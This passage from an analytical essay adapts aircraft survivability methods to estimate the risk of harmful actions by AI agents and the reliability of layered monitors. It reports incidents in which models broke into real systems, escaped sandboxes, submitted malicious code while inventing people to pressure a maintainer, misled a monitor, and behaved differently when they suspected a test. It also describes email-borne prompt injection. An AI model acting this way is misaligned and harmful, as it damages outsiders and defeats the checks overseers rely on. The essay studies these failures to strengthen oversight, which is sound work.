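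Lomazzi and colleagues show the same effect more clearly with two dummy components that back each other up, each with a P_k|h of 0.5. The backup cuts the chance of losing their shared function from 1.3% to 0.1% when the bullet comes from a direction in which the two barely overlap, but only from 0.7% to 0.2% when they line up exactly. The backup still helps in the second case because the bullet has to destroy both components, but it reduces the chance about threefold instead of thirteenfold.

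For the A-20 as a whole, Novak divided a vulnerable area of 300 square feet by a presented area of 399 and got a P_K|H of 0.752. This number means little, because Novak calculated only three squares and estimated the rest, and states in the thesis that the inputs are there to illustrate the method. But the exercise helped Novak design a second version of the aircraft, with the air intakes moved away from the fuel tank, a lower cockpit and shields against flying splinters. Novak based these changes on what lay on each line, so they would have been just as justified if the total had been 200 square feet.

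### After the first hit

Losing one engine may not bring down an aircraft with redundant parts, but it leaves the other engine without a backup, so the second hit is more dangerous than the first. The aircraft's chance of surviving several hits therefore can't be calculated by multiplying the same chance of survival for each hit, as is done for sorties.

Analysts handle this with a Markov chain. They list the possible damage states and, for each one, the probability that the next hit moves the aircraft into each of the others. These probabilities depend only on the aircraft's current state, not on how it got there.

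A small example from warship design shows how much this can matter. In *Towards a novel design perspective for system vulnerability using a Markov chain*, Habben Jansen, Duchateau and Kana (2018) imagined a ship with nine compartments in a three-by-three grid. One system runs through three compartments and another through four, and they cross in the middle one. Each hit disables one compartment at random, along with any system running through it. A single hit disables both systems only if it strikes the middle compartment, which has a probability of 1/9, or 11%. If only hits to the middle counted, the probability after two hits would be 17/81, or 21%. The Markov chain gives 29/81, or 36%, because it also includes the cases where one hit disables one system and the next hit disables the other.

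The chain in this example assumes that nobody repairs anything, but computer systems can often be repaired. If the crew could restore any damaged system before the next hit, the ship would start afresh each time and the two-hit figure would fall back to 21%. So when an agent takes several harmful actions, the time between them matters as much as their number. Ten deletions over ten weeks may do less damage than two within a minute, if staff notice each one and restore what was deleted.

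Choosing the states takes care too. *Combat survivability of hit aircratf* (Woch, Bońkowski and Kłysz, 2013) analysed a Polish training aircraft with two pilots, either of whom could fly it home. One calculation gave a kill probability of 0.122 for a single hit from above, because it counted one of the pilots as indispensable. A Markov chain that required the loss of both pilots gave 0.104 for the same hit.

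A larger problem is the number of states, which can double with every part that may be working or broken. Habben Jansen and colleagues needed 4,096 states for a patrol vessel with 12 connections between its systems, and a company's cloud account may hold thousands of permissions. *Solving the combinatorial explosion problem when calculating the multiple-hit vulnerability of aircraft* avoids listing every state by using Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer plays out many random sequences of hits and counts the losses.

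### Permissions in place of components

One possible translation is to treat each permission as a component. A permission is a critical component if misusing it could lead to an unacceptable loss, and its P_k|h is the chance that a misuse leads to such a loss before anyone can undo the misuse.

| Aircraft | AI agent |
|---|---|
| Critical component | Permission whose misuse could lead to an unacceptable loss |
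| P_k\|h of the component | Chance that a misuse of the permission ends in that loss |
| Presented area, as a share of the whole | Share of the harmful actions carried out that use the permission |
| Shotline | Everything that one harmful action or one stolen password can affect |
| Redundant component | Backup or duplicate that can take over |

Deciding what counts as one permission is harder than deciding what counts as one engine. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes several levels at which an administrator can restrict an agent: which tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, what the tool may act on, how much data the agent gets back, and what it can hand on to another agent. Permission to use a payment tool might be nearly harmless if it covers only payments of up to $50 to known suppliers, but ruinous if it has no limit. A single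 P_k|h for "payments" would hide that difference, so the list needs separate entries wherever a restriction changes the danger.

A fragment also loses energy as it passes through the aircraft. Novak gave the same fuel tank a P_k|h of 0.65 on a test bench, 0.3 on the first shotline and 0.2 on the second, where more of the aircraft stood in front of it. An agent does not slow down in this way, and it may gain access as it proceeds, for example by reading a password in a configuration file. It also does not have to travel in a straight line. The straight line is a simplification even for aircraft, and Pei, Song and Han modified it in *New method for calculating aircraft single-hit vulnerability considering threat ricochet* to account for projectiles that glance off a surface.

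Presented area is the hardest entry in the table to fill in, because permissions have no size. One substitute is reach. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorization for AI agents, describes methods that measure an action's "blast radius" as the set of resources its user can access in a graph of permissions. This measures how much a misuse could affect, but not how likely the misuse is.

Weighting permissions by past use is another option, but a poor one. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis, which found that accounts across several cloud services had used only 1% of their permissions. This weighting would give the other 99% a vulnerable area of zero, although an agent looking for a way to do harm could use any of them. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) adapts the formula that banks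 use for expected loan losses. It multiplies the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its blast radius, and tries to account for dormant permissions by adding a conversion factor for those that an attack might bring into use.

*An Attack Surface Metric* (Manadhata and Wing, 2011) proposed a way to measure how exposed an ordinary program is to attack. The measure counts only the parts of the program that an attacker could use to cause damage, and gives more weight to those that run with full control of the machine. *A Formal Model of the Attack Surface of a Software System* (Manadhata, Kaynar and Wing) scored each such part by the damage it could do, divided by the effort an attacker would need. It also proved that a larger attack surface allows more potential attacks by the same attacker.

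Damage potential corresponds roughly to P_k|h here. Low effort corresponds to a large presented area, since both make a part easier to hit. But an agent that already holds its permissions needs almost no effort to use any of them. Dividing damage potential by effort therefore no longer separates easy targets from hard ones, and the permissions can be ranked only by damage potential.

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, applied the idea to an agent's tools. They count the risky tools an agent can see at each step and weight each one by its effects. A tool scores 4 points if its effects are irreversible, visible to outsiders or involve moving money, 1 point if it makes reversible changes, and 0 if it only reads. An agent summarizing an email, for example, does not need to see the tools for sending, forwarding or deleting mail. In their tests, hiding such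 tools until a trusted check authorized them stopped instructions planted in an email from triggering the dangerous ones. The protection failed when the planted text could forge the authorization. It also does not stop an agent that waits for a genuine authorization and then misuses the tool, which is the case that matters most with a misaligned agent.

### Ten permissions, one of them dangerous

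Suppose an agent has ten permissions. Misusing any of nine of them has a 0.01 chance of ending in an unacceptable loss, and misusing the tenth has a 0.9 chance. All these figures are invented. If the permissions count equally, as ten components of the same size would, a random misuse leads to a loss with probability

(9 × 0.01 + 0.9) ÷ 10 = 0.099

With the same permissions, an agent that picks the worst one causes a loss with probability 0.9, about nine times as high as in the other calculation.

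Aircraft analysts know that the first figure rests on an assumption. Single-hit vulnerability usually refers to a random hit, as Pei, Song and Han, in *A generic calculation model for aircraft single-hit vulnerability assessment*, point out, and designers can adjust the assumption when they know that some places are likelier to be hit. Habben Jansen and colleagues made compartments in the middle of their patrol vessel three times as likely to be hit as those at the stern, and most of the results moved only a little. An agent's preferences can move the result much further. If a share *q* of its harmful actions use the dangerous permission, the probability of a loss is

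0.9*q* + 0.01(1 − *q*)

which rises from 0.099 at *q* = 0.1 to 0.9 at *q* = 1. How an agent might choose, and what it would need to know to choose well, is a separate matter, but an operator who cannot rule out a deliberate choice cannot rule out the upper end.

The earlier four-step example had a susceptibility of one in 100,000 per task. At that susceptibility, the chance of at least one loss in a million independent tasks is about 63% if vulnerability is 0.099 and over 99.9% if it is 0.9.

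Accidental misuses are also spread unevenly over the permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports on a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less powerful tool would have done the job. Six of the agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to reduce such choices with extra instructions and with training that rewards agents for treating powerful tools as a last resort. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) found that telling agents how powerful each tool was cut premature choices of powerful tools by half to two-thirds in the larger models. In most models, however, the main effect was that the agent tried the ordinary tools before turning to the powerful one. In the invented example, if 30% of an agent's accidental misuses involved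 the dangerous permission, the probability of a loss would be 0.277, nearly three times the figure for a random misuse.

Whatever the agent's intentions, the average is also flawed because it depends on how the administrator draws up the list. Add 90 harmless permissions, and the average falls from 0.099 to 0.0099 even though the dangerous permission is unchanged. Replace the dangerous permission with ten narrower ones that are each just as dangerous, and the average of the resulting 19 rises to 0.48. Aircraft analysts avoid the splitting problem, because dividing a fuel tank into ten segments on paper leaves its area unchanged. But harmless area does affect their results. Lomazzi and colleagues' helicopter has a larger area from the side than from the front, and a random hit from the side is less likely to be fatal partly because more of that area is harmless. That effect is real for aircraft,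 since a larger aircraft gives random fragments more harmless places to land, but extra harmless permissions do not make a hostile agent less likely to use the dangerous one.

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) avoids averaging. Its method starts with the losses a company most wants to prevent and uses attack trees to trace them back to the agent's tools. Where several routes lead to the same step, it uses the easiest route. Where a loss requires several steps, it uses the hardest one, because all of them have to succeed. The paper applies the method to OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to a command line, files, email and chat. In one scenario, a customer hides instructions in an email attachment so that the agent sends out other customers' records.

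Cutting the command line off from the network blocked one way of sending the records out. The agent could still email them or hide them in the address of an image that the chat program loads automatically, so the risk stayed at 9, the top score. Averaging the risk over the routes would have lowered the score. It fell to 3 only when both a list of approved email recipients and a filter on links in the agent's messages were in place.

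Scoring a system by its easiest route also ignores how many routes there are, so a system with one moderately easy route gets the same score as a system with 20. Van hamme and colleagues therefore report the full set of routes alongside the easiest one, and they concede that their rule may understate the risk when several moderate routes interact. The ratings are experts' judgements on a three-point scale.

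Even without the average, an operator can rank the permissions, and the ranking may be more useful than the average. In the example, the dangerous permission ranks first whether misuse is random or deliberate. Halving its chance of causing a loss cuts the figure for random misuse from 0.099 to 0.054 and the figure for deliberate misuse from 0.9 to 0.45. Halving the chances for the other nine leaves the figures at about 0.095 and 0.9. An operator who doesn't know how the agent chooses can therefore still tell which permission to deal with first, either by removing it or by making its misuse easier to reverse.

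An operator can usefully add up the scores in a ranking only if the gaps between them reflect the differences in risk. If the nine lesser permissions got 1 point each on Iyer and Babu's scale and the dangerous one got 4, the dangerous one would account for 31% of the total. It accounts for 91% of the total vulnerable area. Removing four of the minor permissions would lower the points score as much as removing the dangerous one, but would hardly change the risk. Iyer and Babu say that the order of the levels matters and the exact value of 4 does not, but they chose their weights to steer an agent towards safer tools, and the values do matter for adding up risks.

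### Shared paths and spreading damage

Ranking permissions one at a time can miss the equivalent of two engines on one shotline. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an incident in which an agent's account could reach both a company's main database and the data needed to recover it. The recovery data would count as a backup on an inventory, but the permission checks did not separate it from the database. A warning in the agent's instructions would not have separated them either, because the agent would have kept the same access. The guide recommends putting control of the backups under a separate administration that the agent cannot reach through normal access requests.

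The ten-permission example shows why a one-by-one review can miss such a pair. Suppose that two of the nine low-risk permissions are deleting the customer records and deleting their backup. Each has only a 0.01 chance of causing a loss, because the other copy survives. Two random misuses would have a 2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 2%, chance of hitting both copies, in either order. But an agent that wanted the records gone would delete both every time. An analyst can find the pair by asking the shotline question, whether one path runs through both a component and its backup, without estimating how likely the agent is to use it.

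Iyer and Babu acknowledge that their labels for single tools do not capture tools that are harmless alone but dangerous in combination. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) is mainly about such combinations. For example, an agent may have no access to sensitive data but be able to approve someone else's access, or it may write to a file that another agent reads and acts on. Parisel draws a graph with an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first could influence the second through a shared file or a direct message. Parisel then treats an agent as having its own powers plus those of every agent it can reach by following the arrows.

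To keep the graph readable, Parisel draws an arrow only if the two agents' permissions span enough of the organization. The span between two resources depends on the lowest branch of the organization chart that contains both, and it shrinks by a factor of four for each level further down that branch is. Two folders within one team therefore score far lower than a finance database and an engineering server. Sensitive resources can raise the score by up to a factor of two. The company sets the threshold as a matter of policy. An arrow shows only that influence is possible and, like a shotline, marks something to inspect.

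The graph partly addresses the difficulty posed by agents that communicate. But it can include only the channels someone has drawn, so it would have missed the unintended channel in the Hugging Face incident.

Damage can also spread beyond what the agent touches, as it did from the A-20's fuel tank to its engine. *MemSentry* (2026), which looks for harmful entries planted in an agent's long-term memory, measures this spread with an "attack radius". This is the fraction of the system's components that an entry names directly or that depend on a named component, directly or through others, within a set number of steps. If an altered price list feeds an ordering program, which feeds the accounts, all three count.

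The attack radius counts everything within reach as affected, whereas Novak estimated how likely the damage was to spread. If damage has a 25% chance of crossing each link in a chain of three dependencies, it reaches the last component only about 1.6% of the time. The attack radius still counts that component as fully as the one next to the source. This is reasonable as a quick upper limit, and it may be the right way to count a component whose loss would be a disaster. But to decide which of 50 links to cut first, the operator needs at least a rough probability for each link, as Novak had for the fuel tank.

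When an agent acts many times, limiting accumulated damage is a simpler alternative to the Markov chain. *Bounded Agents* (2026) gives each resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, and gives each agent an allowance. Every action uses up part of the allowance, and an agent that delegates work cannot pass on a larger allowance than its own. This limits the total score of what a compromised agent can touch, without requiring a list of damage states.

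The bound can be wrong when one component backs up another, because adding their scores understates the harm of losing both. If the records and the backup each score 0.1, an agent with a ceiling of 0.3 can delete both and still have a third of its allowance left. The Markov chain would account for this, because deleting the records puts the system in a state where the backup is indispensable. A practical compromise would be to raise the backup's score to 1 when the records are deleted and lower it again once staff have restored them.

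## Where would the probabilities come from?

The kill chain and the vulnerable-area method both combine many small probabilities into one figure, so that figure is only as accurate as they are. Aircraft engineers get these probabilities from firing weapons at aircraft, computer models and combat records. Analysts of cyber attacks rely mostly on expert judgement. For AI agents, the available sources are staged tests, a few recorded incidents and expert judgement.

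### Firing at aircraft

In live-fire testing, engineers shoot real munitions at components, at larger sections such as a fuelled wing, and sometimes at a complete aircraft. United States law has required such tests for major combat aircraft since the late 1980s. A full-scale shot can destroy very expensive hardware, so a programme can afford far too few to cover every weapon, angle and speed. Engineers use computer models such as the shotline programs for the remaining cases, and use the test results to check how accurate the models are.

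Bryant lists three levels of checking: component tests for a weapon's technical effects, full-scale live fire for the effect on the whole system, and large exercises for the effect on the mission. An operator of AI agents could copy the first two by testing a monitor on its own against a collection of known harmful actions, and then having people attack the full set of safeguards. But unlike a fuel tank, which catches fire as readily on a test range as in combat, an AI model may behave differently when its inputs look like a test.

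### The aircraft that did not return

Combat records are incomplete because analysts can examine damage only on aircraft that came back. Abraham Wald, a statistician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group during the Second World War, worked out how to account for the aircraft that didn't. The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted his memoranda in 1980 as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors*.

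In one of Wald's examples, 400 aircraft go out. Of these, 320 return without a hit, 32 with one hit, 20 with two, 4 with three, 2 with four and 2 with five. The other 20 are missing. If *q* is the chance of surviving any one hit, then 20 aircraft returning with two hits implies that 20/*q*² would have returned with two if no hit had been fatal. Adding up all the groups must give the number of aircraft that were hit, which is the 60 that returned with damage plus the 20 missing:

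32/*q* + 20/*q*² + 4/*q*³ + 2/*q*⁴ + 2/*q*⁵ = 80

The solution is *q* ≈ 0.85, so each hit has about a 15% chance of bringing the aircraft down. The returning aircraft alone carry 102 hits, none of them fatal.

The equation assumes that enemy fire caused every loss, and that a fifth hit is no more dangerous than a first. Wald also derived limits for cases in which the danger changes from hit to hit. Estimating the vulnerability of a particular part also requires an assumption about where hits land on all the aircraft, including the missing ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that the engines make up 20% of the target and should take 20% of the hits, but account for only 12% of the hits on returning aircraft. If the overall chance of surviving a hit is 0.85, the chance of surviving an engine hit is 0.85 × 12/20, or 0.51.

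According to the American Mathematical Society's *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, the only evidence of this work is the memoranda and two short, vague mentions in a memoir by Allen Wallis, a member of the same group. The popular scene in which Wald tells officers to armour the places without bullet holes is probably an invention.

Wald knew that 20 aircraft were missing, but an operator who counts only detected misconduct doesn't know how many cases are missing, because a harmful action that nobody notices is recorded as an ordinary finished task. Ten detected cases could mean 20 in all if the monitors catch half of them, or 200 if they catch 5%. The missing cases also got past the safeguards, so they are the ones needed to estimate P_pass.

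Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran into this problem in 2026. It searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which a model had broken into real third-party systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no others as severe.

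Even a complete search can miss cases if the reviewer is easy to mislead. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on three of the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried the company most, in which a model called Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository for Python software. The model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the whole environment as simulated. Monitors that can block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably.

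An operator can estimate what fraction of harmful actions the monitors miss by planting some and counting how many are caught. The operator can also compare two detectors. Suppose staff find 40 cases, software finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The software found half of the staff's cases, so if it also found half of all cases, its 30 cases imply a total of 60. This estimate is too low if both detectors miss the same well-hidden cases, as they probably would with an agent that is trying to hide.

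### Experts' intervals

Bryant thinks probabilities are hard to develop for missiles and much harder for cyber weapons. The 2024 briefing recommends breaking an attack into small steps, using data where they exist and asking experts about the rest. Bryant believes that data on the stages of cyber attacks often exist, but that they are hard to find and some are classified.

In the intrusion detection example in Bryant's *Aircraft Cyber Combat Survivability (ACCS)*, the input for each of the six steps is a 90% interval, a range that should contain the true value nine times in ten. The interval for the first step is 72.8% to 85.4%. A simulation combines the six intervals and gives a P_K between 12.7% and 19.6%, again with 90% confidence.

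That output range is right only if the errors at the six steps are unrelated. The simulation evidently treated them that way, because the output's standard deviation of 2.08 percentage points is almost exactly what independent draws from the six intervals would give. But the same experts scored every step, and experts who overrate attackers at one step may well overrate them at the others. In the extreme case where all six errors move together, the range runs from 9.6% (the product of the lower bounds) to 26.0% (the product of the upper bounds), more than twice as wide.

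This problem affects the case for the intrusion detection system less than it affects the range. Under the same extreme assumption, P_K with the system runs from 3.9% to 12.7%, which overlaps with the range for the original design. But a shared error would push both estimates in the same direction. The system cuts P_K from 9.6% to 3.9% at the low end and from 26.0% to 12.7% at the high end, more than halving it in both cases.

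Shared errors matter less when an attack has few steps. The attack on the notional drone had only two, with intervals of 30–70% and 65–85%, and Bryant's combined range was 21.9% to 53.1%. If the two errors were perfectly correlated, the range would be 19.5% to 59.5%, only about 28% wider. Splitting an attack into more steps makes each question easier to answer but increases the effect of shared errors. An AI operator could look for these errors by asking experts to forecast the results of staged tests before it runs them.

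### Staged tests and a real incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, accidentally collected data on misconduct by AI agents. Its agents were attempting a cybersecurity challenge that required them to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. The testers had given them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report*. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

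In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. An alert about traffic through Tor, a network that hides where data comes from, led staff to the incident, but they established its full extent only by reviewing all 122 runs.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent. They weren't entirely independent, because one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts and later agents followed them. Setup mistakes in some runs also led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. UK AISI cautions that it can't yet say how likely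 such behaviour is in other conditions.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment before Mythos 5 submitted the code, with simulated responses in place of the internet, to find out what had driven the attack. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the agent's summary of its earlier work to show that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. The agent still attacked in every sample. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

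But when asked directly after about four edits, Mythos 5 usually called the attack harmful and out of scope. Several other models showed a similar gap between what they said and what they did. Asking a model what it would do is therefore a poor way to estimate P_attempt.

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent stuck on a challenge could attack an outsider.

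| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason for stopping short, in the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
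| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly cited the limits of the task, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited obstacles, so GPT-5.5 might attack more often where attacking is easier. These rates combine P_attempt with some of P_reach, so multiplying them by a separate estimate of P_reach would count the same obstacles twice.

Changing the scenario can also change the rate greatly. When Anthropic recreated elements of its own incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved in about 30% of runs, compared with 1% and 0.3%, respectively, in UK AISI's scenarios. These results don't contradict each other, because the setups and the harmful actions differed. A model therefore has no single P_attempt, so an operator needs tests that resemble the tasks the agent will do.

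A test by Anthropic in November 2026 came closer to isolating the attempt. The company deliberately weakened a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running an agent, and counted how often models used files or passwords from outside it. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives rates of 3.1% of scenarios for Mythos 5.2, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5. The drop from 39% to 3.1% is much too large to be noise in a test of any reasonable size, but the precision of the 3.1% depends on the number of scenarios. With 31 failures in 1,000 independent scenarios, the 95% confidence interval would be about 2% to 4%, and with 3 in 100 it would be about 0.6% to 8.5%.

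### How many trials are enough?

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, found no confirmed sabotage by any of the four models they tested. A clean result of this kind puts a ceiling on the failure rate, and the ceiling depends on the number of trials. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

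(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an event never occurs in 100 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3%. With 300 trials, the bound falls to about 1%. The 19 unsanctioned actions in UK AISI's incident did no known harm, but even if they had been independent, P_loss could have been as high as 15% at the same confidence level.

Runs of the same scenario are rarely independent. Järviniemi and colleagues must have run their 100 scenarios several times to get a failure rate of 0.3% for Mythos 5.1, since one failure in 100 runs would be 1%. If three runs of one scenario have a correlation of 0.5, then 300 runs give about as much information as 150 independent ones, and seeing no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate closer to 2% than 1%.

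Multiplication seems to offer a great saving. Suppose each of two layers stops all 300 harmful actions in its own test. Each miss rate is then below about 1%, and multiplying the two ceilings gives 1 in 10,000 from only 600 trials. Testing the two layers together until they had established the same ceiling would take about 30,000. (Two separate 95% ceilings guarantee only 90% confidence that both hold. About 370 clean trials for each layer would bring that back to 95%.)

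The saving comes entirely from assuming that the layers fail independently. If both layers miss the same kind of action, the joint miss rate could be close to 1%, and the 600 trials would not have shown it. The kill chain avoids this assumption by using the second layer's miss rate on actions that the first has already missed. But if the first layer misses 1% of harmful actions, testers need about 30,000 of them to collect 300 misses. They can collect them sooner by searching for actions that beat the first layer, although those may differ from what an agent would try.

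Testing the complete system on ordinary tasks would take longer still. The operator in the earlier example needed a P_K of about one in 100 million to have a 99% chance of completing a million tasks without a loss. Establishing that directly would take about 300 million tasks without a loss, 300 times as many as the operator wanted to run. At such low rates, the operator has to break the risk into steps and make an assumption about how the steps combine.

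### When the model suspects a test

These calculations all assume that an agent behaves in tests as it will in real use. But models increasingly suspect that they are being tested. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues found that more recent Claude models did so much more often. A model can consider this possibility without believing it, but if suspicion makes it behave better, the test results will still look too good.

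Suppose, with invented figures, that a model suspects a test in 95% of 1,000 runs and misbehaves in 30 of them, or 3%. If suspicion makes no difference, its rate in real use might also be about 3%. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, all 30 failures come from the other 50 runs, a rate of 60%. Suspicion also weakens the evidence from trials without misbehavior. If 300 such trials were all free of suspicion, they would put a ceiling of about 1% on the failure rate. At the same 95% rate of suspicion, only 15 would be, which raises the ceiling to about 18%.

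The test result would also hold in real use if the model were equally suspicious there, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that some models in real use do state that they are in a simulation. So an operator would need to measure both suspicion and its effect on behaviour, in tests and in real use. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic has largely omitted the effect on behaviour. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal states, and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that outsiders can't learn from this which way the choices changed or by how much.

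Suspicion can also raise the measured rate, because a model that thinks it is in a simulation may attack believing there is no victim. In 89% of its runs in UK AISI's scenarios, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its measured rate of 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. For the newer Claude models, UK AISI worries that the measured rate is too low. These models suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 did and attacked much less, but Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from better detection of tests.

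Real incidents don't have quite this problem, because the people affected are real whatever the model believes. But such incidents are rare, and even then Mythos 5 described its victims as simulated.

### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers in other fields have long had to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to observe. Nuclear engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment in the 1970s for this purpose. They trace the possible routes from an initial fault to a serious accident, estimate the chance that each safeguard along the way fails, and add up the probabilities of all the routes.

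*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) proposes a version for general-purpose AI. Assessors look for hazards using a taxonomy of a system's capabilities, knowledge and access. They trace the routes from each hazard to harm in society, then rate severity and likelihood against reference scales and record their reasons. This can reveal routes that an analyst might otherwise overlook, and it lets a second assessor see exactly where the two disagree. However, it doesn't supply the missing data, and an assessor who is too optimistic about a system in general will be too optimistic about every route.

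A nuclear analyst can also draw on years of records for thousands of similar pumps and valves. AI developers replace their models within months, and the new model may behave very differently. In UK AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 attacked 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1. An operator who judged Mythos 5.1 by Mythos 5's record would have been far too pessimistic, and the same method could just as easily be too optimistic about the next release.

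Perhaps for this reason, Anthropic states its overall risk in words. The argument in its *Risk Report* (2026) is a series of linked claims, including that unknown severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely" and that catastrophic harm from it is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". Words avoid false precision, but they are hard to combine. If "very unlikely" means 1% to 5%, and "somewhat likely" means 50% to 75%, the chance of unmitigated misalignment is from 0.25% to 2.5%. Words also make it hard to see how much new evidence has changed an estimate. After the 2026 incidents, the company raised its rating for this kind of risk from "very low" to "low", according to its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and readers have to guess whether that is a doubling or a tenfold increase.

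Numerical ranges would at least show where more testing would help most. Because P_K is a product of these factors, testing would help most on the factor with the largest ratio between its highest and lowest plausible values. If P_loss might be anywhere from 20% to 40%, and P_attempt from one in 100,000 to one in 100, better tests of the backups would hardly narrow the range for P_K.

An operator who cannot estimate P_attempt can set it to 1, as AI control researchers often do when they assume the agent is trying to cause harm. In the invented example from the four-step chain, this raises P_K from three in a million to three in a thousand. Setting P_attempt to 1 is less drastic than the worst-case assumptions Barnett criticised, because the operator can still compare reach, pass and loss, which depend largely on the operator's own systems, where testing is easiest.

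## When does multiplying the layers' failure rates give the wrong answer?

An operator who sets P_attempt to 1 is relying on the safeguards, and above all on a low P_pass, the chance that no layer stops a harmful action. The obvious way to estimate P_pass is to test each layer separately and multiply the miss rates. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) does this for a chatbot whose user tries to persuade it to break its rules. In its illustration, the model complies with 40% of such attempts, an input filter misses 30%, and an output filter misses 50%. Multiplying these rates gives an estimate that 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%, of attempts get through.

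Multiplying the failure rates is right only if each layer stops the same share of the attempts that got past the others as it does of attempts in general. Darapaneni and colleagues give reasons why it may not. For example, the same input can get past two layers built from the same family of models, and a message in Telugu typed in Latin letters may be unreadable to both filters. In the worst case, every attempt that gets past the first filter also gets past the model and the second filter, so 30% get through, five times the estimate.

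A kill chain multiplies the first layer's miss rate by the second layer's miss rate on the actions the first missed, so the result is exact even when the layers' failures are not independent. The error comes from using the second layer's miss rate on all harmful actions instead.

### How wrong the product can be

If the stand-alone miss rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

P(both miss) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ + covariance

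The covariance is the joint miss rate minus the product of the layers' individual miss rates. It is zero if the layers fail independently, positive if they tend to miss the same actions, and negative if they tend to miss different ones.

The stand-alone miss rates limit the joint miss rate. It can't exceed the smaller of the two, because every joint miss is also a miss by the better layer. It also can't be less than *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1, because two sets of misses that add up to more than 100% of the actions must overlap. Two layers that miss 70% and 60% therefore miss at least 30% together. For two layers that each miss 10%, the lower limit is negative, so the joint miss rate could be anything from zero to 10%, and the product, 1%, is near the optimistic end of that range.

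### A hard tenth

Suppose, with invented figures, that one harmful action in ten is hard to recognize, perhaps because it looks like routine maintenance. Each of two layers misses 82% of the hard actions and 2% of the rest, which gives it a stand-alone miss rate of

0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.10

Suppose also that neither layer affects the other, so that on any particular action their chances of a miss are independent. The joint miss rate is then

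0.1 × 0.82² + 0.9 × 0.02² = 0.068

or 6.8%, nearly seven times the 1% that multiplication predicts.

The layers' misses overlap so much because the first layer misses mostly hard cases, which make up only 10% of all harmful actions but 82% of its misses. The second layer misses 68% of the harmful actions that get past the first, although it missed only 10% in its own test. The combined miss rate is therefore 10% × 68% = 6.8%, not 10% × 10% = 1%.

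A third layer of the same kind barely helps, because almost everything that reaches it is hard to catch. It lowers the joint miss rate from 6.8% to 5.5%, whereas multiplying the layers' miss rates gives 0.1%. Reaching 1% would take 12 such layers.

This error would change the operator's decision in the four-step example of an agent's kill chain. With the other three probabilities unchanged, an operator who multiplied the miss rates of three such layers would expect a 6% chance of at least one loss in a million tasks, but the actual chance would be 96%.

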